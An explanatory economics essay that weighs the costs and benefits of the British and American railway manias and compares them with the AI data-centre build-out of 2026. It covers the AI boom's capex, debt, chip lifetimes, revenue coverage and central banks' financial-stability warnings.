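Mercer also objected that dividing earnings by construction spending does not give a true rate of return, because this ignores how long the assets last. Suppose a railroad spends $100m on equipment that earns $11.6m a year for 20 years and is then worthless. The ratio is 11.6%, but the true rate of return, the discount rate at which the earnings are worth $100m, is about 9.8%. According to Mercer, track lasted about 10 years, equipment 20 and structures 50, so Fogel's single decade covered only part of the original investment's life.

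These estimates support the claim that railroads benefited many people besides their owners, but not that it took a mania to build the Union Pacific. Mercer (1969), in *Land Grants to American Railroads*, notes that by Fogel's figures the Union Pacific was profitable without its land grant. Fogel thought private investors would have considered the project too risky at the time. Duran (2008), in *The role of markets, governments, and new goods on transport improvements*, disagrees, finding that investors should have expected a profit. The railroad could not match the prices of ships sailing around Cape Horn, but it could charge more because its journey took about a week instead of several months.

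An average private return also hides differences in how much individuals earned. *The Central Pacific Railroad and the Railroad Land Grant Controversy* (Fleisig, 1975) estimates that the Central Pacific's four main promoters earned between 90% and 493% a year on the $60,000 they put in, depending on the assumptions. They controlled the companies that built the line, and they profited from its construction. The historian Richard White doubts that anyone can settle how profitable either railroad was, and points out in his notes for The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* that the companies' account books were corrupt.

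### Bankrupt railroads and duplicate lines

Many later American railroads could not pay their debts. In the eighteen years to 1893, which included the long slump after the panic of 1873, creditors forced the sale of 549 railroads with more than 57,000 miles of line, about a third of the country's mileage in 1893. Another panic began that year, and by December court-appointed receivers were running railroads with 24% of the country's mileage and 22% of its railroad capital, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's. Daggett (1908) counts another 40,503 miles sold in foreclosure between 1894 and 1898.

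Trains kept running after a railroad went bankrupt, so customers could still benefit from a line that had ruined its investors. But the public benefit of lines that duplicated each other is harder to see. White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the transcontinental railroads' social costs may have exceeded their benefits. In a review of the book, Bogart (2013) says its strongest evidence is the parallel lines across thinly populated states such as Kansas and North Dakota.

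Bogart is less convinced by the rest of White's accounting. White sometimes counts land grants and the losses of particular farmers as social costs, although much of this was a transfer from some people to others. Bogart also notes that nobody had shown the money would have earned more elsewhere. By 1910 American railroads were among the most productive in the world, though better management since the 1890s may explain some of that.

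### What Britain might have built instead

William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that funding railways through a bubble had left Britain with "a very inefficiently designed rail network" that still causes problems. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally. If planning could have given Britain the same service with fewer lines, the mania's benefit to society should be measured as whatever it achieved beyond the planned network, minus the cost of the duplicate lines.

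Government planning would not necessarily have been better, though. The historian Mark Casson argues that Britain would have had a more efficient network if the Board of Trade, a government department, had kept the larger planning role it held from mid-1844 to mid-1845. *Early British Railway System/Casson Counterfactual* (2016) replies that more government involvement would probably have produced an even less efficient network than the wasteful one Britain got. Some eminent railway engineers shared that view in the early 1850s. Quinn's comparison with Europe is fair, but the quality of planning matters as much as whether there was any.

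Britain's third railway mania, in the 1860s, is harder for defenders of bubbles to justify. It cost about £170m, close to 20% of a year's GDP, and extended the network from about 10,000 miles to 15,000, but the country already had its main lines. Odlyzko told Harford it was debatable whether the social gains outweighed investors' losses. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how promoters would plan a line between two towns served by rival companies and invite both to buy it. The buyer could use the line to take its rival's traffic. Such a line could be valuable to the buyer but add little for passengers.

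Some people at the time thought the losses were worth it. One letter to *The Times* argued that even overpriced railways that ruined their investors brought the nation a net benefit. The writer added that the same people would probably have wasted their money on something less useful. If so, the railways look much better, because the money would have been lost anyway with less to show for it. But the writer offered no evidence for this, and many savers might have bought government bonds instead.

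A crash can also leave investors more cautious than they were before the boom. The railway mania of the 1840s overcame their caution for a few years, but after the losses almost nobody would buy ordinary railway shares. Odlyzko sums up the mood around 1860 as "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Promoters instead sold more bonds and preference shares, often with misleading accounts, so the next boom depended more on debt.

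### When banks pay for the boom

The harm can also spread to people who never invested. Quinn told Harford that a bursting bubble has limited effects when banks have stayed out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. Morck similarly argues that a crash is more likely to stay within the stock market if there was less lending during the boom.

A bank's losses affect its other customers. Suppose a bank has $100bn of loans, financed by $92bn of deposits and other debt and $8bn from its shareholders. It then loses $4bn on railway loans. To restore its shareholders' stake to 8% of its loans without raising new capital, it must shrink its lending from $96bn to $50bn. This removes another $46bn of credit, much of it from businesses that had nothing to do with railways. Investors who lose $4bn of their own savings on railway shares may spend less, but the loss doesn't force them to cut lending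 to others.

The panic of 1873 fits this explanation. It began with the failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed the Northern Pacific railroad. In the British boom of the 1860s, the London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866 during a long fall in railway shares, and Odlyzko traces both to the same risky financing. The dot-com crash hit shareholders hardest and led to only a mild American recession. These cases make the claim plausible, but they differ in many other ways, and even the 1840s mania overlapped with a financial crisis in 1847.

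### Whole networks and extra lines

Economists have measured the value of entire railway networks more carefully than the value of what manias added to them. In a later study, Fogel calculated how much more it would have cost to move America's farm goods by water and wagon in 1890. The extra cost was 1.8% of national output, and he thought the figure for all goods would be at most 5%. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001), the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz object that Fogel used 1890 water rates, which competition from railroads had helped keep down. Without trains, they argue, dock unions and shipping companies at bottlenecks such as New Orleans could have charged more.

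Newer studies estimate benefits beyond savings on freight. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) measured each county's access to markets across the country and found that a 1% improvement raised the county's farmland value by about 1.1%. Kshirsagar cites work by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, who found that railroads greatly raised productivity across the economy by helping manufacturers and other businesses expand.

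Even the largest of these estimates compares having the railroads with having none. Judging a mania requires knowing which lines it added and when companies would otherwise have built them. If a useful line would have opened ten years later without the mania, the mania provided ten extra years of service. A duplicate line may have provided almost nothing. White accepts that the American West would have developed more slowly without the early transcontinental railroads, but thinks slower development would have avoided much of the waste. Fogel's and Mercer's returns do not settle whether he is right, because they cover railroads that were worth building for their private returns alone and leave out the cost of the recessions that followed railway booms.

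## The AI data-centre build-out as of December 2026

Much of the money now going into AI data centres buys equipment that will go out of date far sooner than the surplus lines of the railway manias, which lasted for decades. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as telling investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years.

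AI models can write software and carry out long tasks with little human help, and customers pay billions of dollars a month to use them. Investors disagree about whether those payments will grow fast enough to cover the cost of building the data centres.

### What the largest companies are spending

Four companies plan to spend between $720bn and $740bn in 2026. The spending plans in the table come from Fitzgerald, and the other figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex.

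| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September | Cloud revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | −$33.5bn | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195bn–$205bn | −$9.1bn | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $18.6bn | 48% |
| Meta | $135bn–$145bn | −$2.1bn | Earns mainly from advertising |

In the third quarter the four spent more than $210bn, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1tn between them, and 王 reports that the industry expects $1.3tn.

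The bond investor PIMCO's summary of analysts' forecasts puts 2027 spending by the five largest cloud companies lower, at $870bn, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). But PIMCO's figure for 2026 is $690bn, less than four companies alone now plan to spend, so its 2027 figure is probably also too low.

This spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62bn in the twelve months to September, from $209bn a year earlier. The rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

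A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. If it pays $60bn for servers it will use for six years, its cash falls by $60bn at once, but its accounts spread the cost at $10bn a year. While spending is growing quickly, cash flow therefore makes the business look weaker than it is, and profit looks better than it will once the accounts include the full yearly cost of the purchases.

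Revenue is also growing quickly. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power, took in about $110bn in the third quarter. Their growth rates imply about $71bn a year earlier, so revenue rose by roughly 56%. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8bn and Google's made $11.1bn. The revenue and profit figures include ordinary computing as well as AI, and Google's also include sales of its own chips.

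Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres on a large scale, has much less room for error. *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), a July news item from the Chinese site 中财网, reported that Oracle's long-term debt had risen from $96bn to $149bn in about a year, against $31bn of cash, and that S&P had cut its credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the biggest customers for this computing develop AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of about $400m in 2024 and $4.6bn in 2025. Global Rift, which draws on filings and press reports, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and almost $17bn in the third quarter alone.

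On 18 November Anthropic raised $81.3bn by selling shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed at $97.17 the next day, which valued the company at about $1.76tn, or 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it probably involved no cash. Of the $80.7bn it lost in the first half, $72.4bn came from notes and similar instruments that it had issued to investors. These instruments rise in value when the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693m, and operations brought in $3.9bn of cash.

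Anthropic's promises to buy computing are a much larger risk. Reuters reported that its draft prospectus listed at least $518bn of commitments over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it could not cancel. They included $111bn to Google and $110bn to Amazon. By the day of the share offering, The Motley Fool put the total at about $895bn, with around half due by 2030.

If Anthropic had to pay that half evenly from 2027 to 2030, it would owe about $112bn a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68bn a year, so revenue would have to rise by roughly two thirds just to pay for computing. It could reach that level within months at its recent growth rate. If revenue stopped growing, the money from the share sale would cover the gap for less than two years, even with no other costs. Nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two customers.

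OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had revenue of $5.7bn in the first quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, and used $3.7bn of cash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed infrastructure commitments of roughly $1.4tn over eight years. OpenAI does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need revenue of nearly $200bn a year, about nine times its rate in early 2026. HSBC analysts have estimated that its plans cost $207bn more than the funding it has secured.

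### Who is borrowing

Unlike most of the fibre carriers of the 1990s, the largest AI builders are established and profitable, and until this year they paid for most of their data centres from their own cash flow. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have borrowed $326bn in 2026, triple the previous year's total, according to Global Rift.

Estimates of AI debt vary widely because they cover different things. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the first figure in the table. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) gives the balance-sheet debt, and EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the rest. "Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest cloud data centres.

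| What it counts | Amount | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales in 2026 | more than $305bn | Bank of England |
| Debt sold to finance advanced computing, by October 2026 | more than $680bn | Federal Reserve |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | more than $800bn | Federal Reserve |
| Leases that have not yet begun | more than $1tn | Federal Reserve |
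| Guarantees and contract commitments | more than $2tn | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debt and commitments combined | just over $4tn | Bank of England |

The $680bn overlaps with the companies' balance-sheet debt, so adding the two would count some loans twice. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, did not discount the leases and commitments, which makes them look larger relative to debt than they are. Lease payments of $1tn spread evenly over 15 years are worth about $650bn today at a 6% discount rate. Even so, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these obligations have grown faster than debt at seven companies.

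Meta's data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas show how a company can take on an obligation without borrowing. The projects are expected to cost $41bn, of which Meta is contributing 20%, or about $8bn, and its partners must provide the other $33bn. Meta will then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. It owes nothing directly to its partners' lenders, but those lenders presumably depend on its rent.

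Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. A similar figure from the Bank of England is 8%, but it counts only hyperscalers and compares them with investment-grade companies worldwide.

Even S&P may not see all of the debt. Mark Habib, its head of digital infrastructure ratings, said in October that the largest companies might have more AI-related exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

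### Idle fibre and scarce computing

AI companies in 2026 are short of data-centre capacity, whereas telecoms carriers in 2002 had lit only perhaps a quarter of their long-distance fibre. Microsoft spent about $5bn less than it planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Its customers had signed contracts for $677bn of future business, 73% more than a year earlier, and it expected its Azure cloud service to grow by 49% to 50% in the next quarter.

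The current shortage of capacity is the clearest difference from the fibre glut of 2002. It is weaker evidence against a glut in 2028, because fibre was also short in 1997, before most of the new cable was ready. Companies order capacity during a shortage and receive it later, when demand may have changed.

The value of signed contracts also depends on whether the customers can pay. Carriers that bought fibre from one another during the telecom boom depended on new money from investors, and so does OpenAI. In the first quarter it used 65 cents of its cash reserves for every dollar it received from customers, so investors were in effect paying part of its computing bill. Anthropic fits the comparison less well, because its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

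### How long the chips last

A buried cable can carry traffic for decades, although better fibre replaced much of the cable from the 1990s. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because new ones quickly surpass them and constant heavy use wears them out. In its accounts, Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for servers and seven to 40 years for data centres.

Suppose a company buys $100m of chips and its investors require a 10% annual return. After running costs, the company must earn about $23m a year from the chips if they last six years, or about $40m a year if they last three.

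Kshirsagar's range for chips' useful life may be too short while computing is scarce. An old chip is worth running as long as customers will pay more than the cost of its electricity and upkeep, which they may do if they cannot get a newer one. If supply overtakes demand, owners will switch off the oldest chips first. Owners who had planned on six years would then face both a glut and a shorter useful life for their chips.

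Being early also costs more when assets are short-lived. Suppose customers arrive two years late but then pay what the company expected. At a 10% discount rate, an asset that earns a steady income forever loses 17% of its value. Chips that last six years from the day of purchase lose 40%, because two of their six earning years have gone. Railway shareholders in the 1830s could wait about six years for good dividends, but these chips would be worthless by then.

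A surplus of chips should disappear faster than a surplus of fibre, because the owners need only stop replacing them. Buildings and power connections would last longer, and Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy them cheaply after a crash. Kshirsagar expects the public to gain less from leftover data centres than it gained from old railways and cables, because new companies could not compete using outdated chips.

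### Efficiency and price

Wavelength-division multiplexing left fibre unused by multiplying what each strand could carry, and better software could leave chips idle by reducing the computing each task needs. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI system, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a developer needs a tenth as much computing for each task, it needs half as many chips when usage grows fivefold, but twice as many when usage grows twentyfold.

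So far usage seems to have grown faster than efficiency. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, according to 王. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. Spending by Bedrock's large corporate customers grew nearly sevenfold. If their token use grew as fast as the service's total, they paid about 60% less per token.

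Bedrock's average price per token would have had to fall by 94% for customers' spending to stay flat, as revenue did in the example of the invented network. One year of growth at one service can't show that the growth will continue. Fibre carriers' traffic also grew tenfold a year for a period in the mid-1990s.

### Suppliers that back their customers

Lucent and Nortel lent money to the carriers that bought their equipment, but today's chip makers more often support their customers indirectly. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found that chip makers frequently guarantee the resale value of chips that customers pledge to lenders.

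Suppose a young cloud company borrows $80m to buy $100m of chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $40m after three years. If the borrower then fails and the chips sell for $15m, the chip maker owes $25m. Old chips are most likely to be cheap during a surplus, when the chip maker will also be selling fewer new ones.

Cloud companies and chip makers also buy stakes in AI developers that buy computing from them, an arrangement known as circular financing. Amazon, for instance, has invested heavily in Anthropic, which has promised to spend $110bn with Amazon. A developer with real customers might have bought the same computing anyway, so the arrangement does not prove that demand is artificial. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a large customer.

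Such exposure has already hurt Alphabet, whose net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because its stakes in other companies lost value.

### Can revenue cover the data centres?

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to also cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

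Two years of 64% annual growth would multiply revenue by 2.7. If revenue is now 1.43 times the yearly cost, it would then be about 3.8 times today's cost, roughly matching the yearly cost once the committed data centres are included. The table shows the effect of slower growth.

| Revenue growth a year | Share of yearly cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| 64% | 100% |
| 56% (the three cloud businesses' recent rate) | 90% |
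| 40% (roughly what Amazon expects from its cloud business) | 73% |

AI revenue may grow faster than cloud revenue as a whole, so the last two rows only indicate scale. They show that revenue could nearly double in two years and still leave more than a quarter of the cost uncovered. Companies could reduce that cost by cancelling chip orders, as Warren and Gildea point out, but that would hurt the chip makers.

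Their article does not explain which revenue and costs the 143% includes, and the figure could change a great deal depending on the assumed life of the chips. Suppose revenue is $143 for every $100 of yearly cost, and $60 of that cost is for chips that last six years. If the chips last only three years, their yearly cost doubles to $120, the total rises to $160, and revenue covers only 89% of it.

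Infrastructure revenue can also include money that AI developers raised from investors. If a developer pays a cloud company $100 but receives only $70 from its own customers, the cloud company still records $100 of revenue. Strong old projects can also raise an average enough to hide weak new ones. The York and North Midland Railway had both kinds of project in the late 1840s.

### The sell-off in early November

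Investors had already become nervous before November. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall since the company listed, after it reported its results. Heavy AI spending was one reason, but advertising revenue had also missed expectations, and a $5.2bn payment for a European Union fine had reduced cash flow.

Labia's *Economic view* (2026) reports that technology shares then fell sharply in the first week of November, for the third time in a few weeks. In Taiwan, where much of the stock market depends on chip making, the main index fell by a record 3,737.67 points, though this may not be a record in percentage terms, since the same percentage fall takes off more points when an index is high. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) links the fall in Taiwan to uncertainty about American data-centre policy after the midterm elections.

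Labia describes a moderate recovery that Friday and early the following week. Less than two weeks later, investors bought $81.3bn of Anthropic's shares and pushed the price up by 17% on the first day. AI companies could still raise money after the sell-off, but a successful sale is poor evidence about what will follow. Amazon raised money shortly before the Nasdaq peaked in 2000.

The Bank of England still thought share prices looked high on some measures in late November, despite the falls, according to 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

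### The case for the builders

Optimists can point to paying customers and to cloud businesses that already make large profits. Unlike the carriers, the biggest builders also earn money from advertising, software and online shopping. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He says of the company's plan, "We can fund this," though he admits that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient.

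They can also argue that AI companies will keep more of the value they create than railways or carriers did. Kshirsagar gives three reasons. AI companies charge for each use, and no regulator limits their rates. They can see which of their customers' products are succeeding. They also sell products that compete with their customers' products, whereas railways did not run farms. Kshirsagar worries about what this would mean for the public, but it would benefit shareholders.

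His argument depends on customers having few alternatives. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could push prices down, as could competition among the cloud companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that open-weight models have continued to improve. If prices fall, the owners of the data centres might handle far more usage without keeping much of its value, as the fibre carriers did.

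### The case against the builders

Pessimists can accept that AI works and will be widely adopted. They argue that the builders have promised to spend so much on such short-lived assets that even very fast growth could be too slow to recoup the spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) goes as far as to say that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

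For most of these firms that seems a distant risk, because they could cut their spending and rely on income from their older businesses. But they could not stop spending immediately. Alphabet had $924bn of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four years of capex at its 2026 rate. It had another $152bn of obligations, including leases that had not begun. Oracle and OpenAI have much less income from older businesses.

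The problem is made worse by a few companies being one another's investors, suppliers and customers, so a disappointment at one could reduce revenue, share values and lending at several others. AI builders rely less on a single forecast than the fibre carriers did, because each can see its own customers' orders, but many of those orders come from the same few developers.

### Warnings from central banks

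In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of market participants, 87% named AI as an important risk to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50% in May (赵, 2026, *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*). Their concerns included high share prices, complicated financing and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure reflects more than fear of an overbuild. The Federal Reserve compared the build-out with the telecom boom and found that investment might soon grow faster than it did then.

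In November, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. In a passage quoted by New Left Review, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that if AI investment and share prices fell together, the damage could be greater than earlier booms suggest.

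These institutions are mostly concerned with who would bear the losses from a crash, though none of them predicted one. The largest American banks have close to $1tn of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities involved in financing advanced computing. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds hold more of the debt. Shareholders bore the main losses from the dot-com crash, but after a year of heavy borrowing, lenders would share the losses from an AI crash. The Bank of England found that the autumn's market falls had so far spread little between markets.
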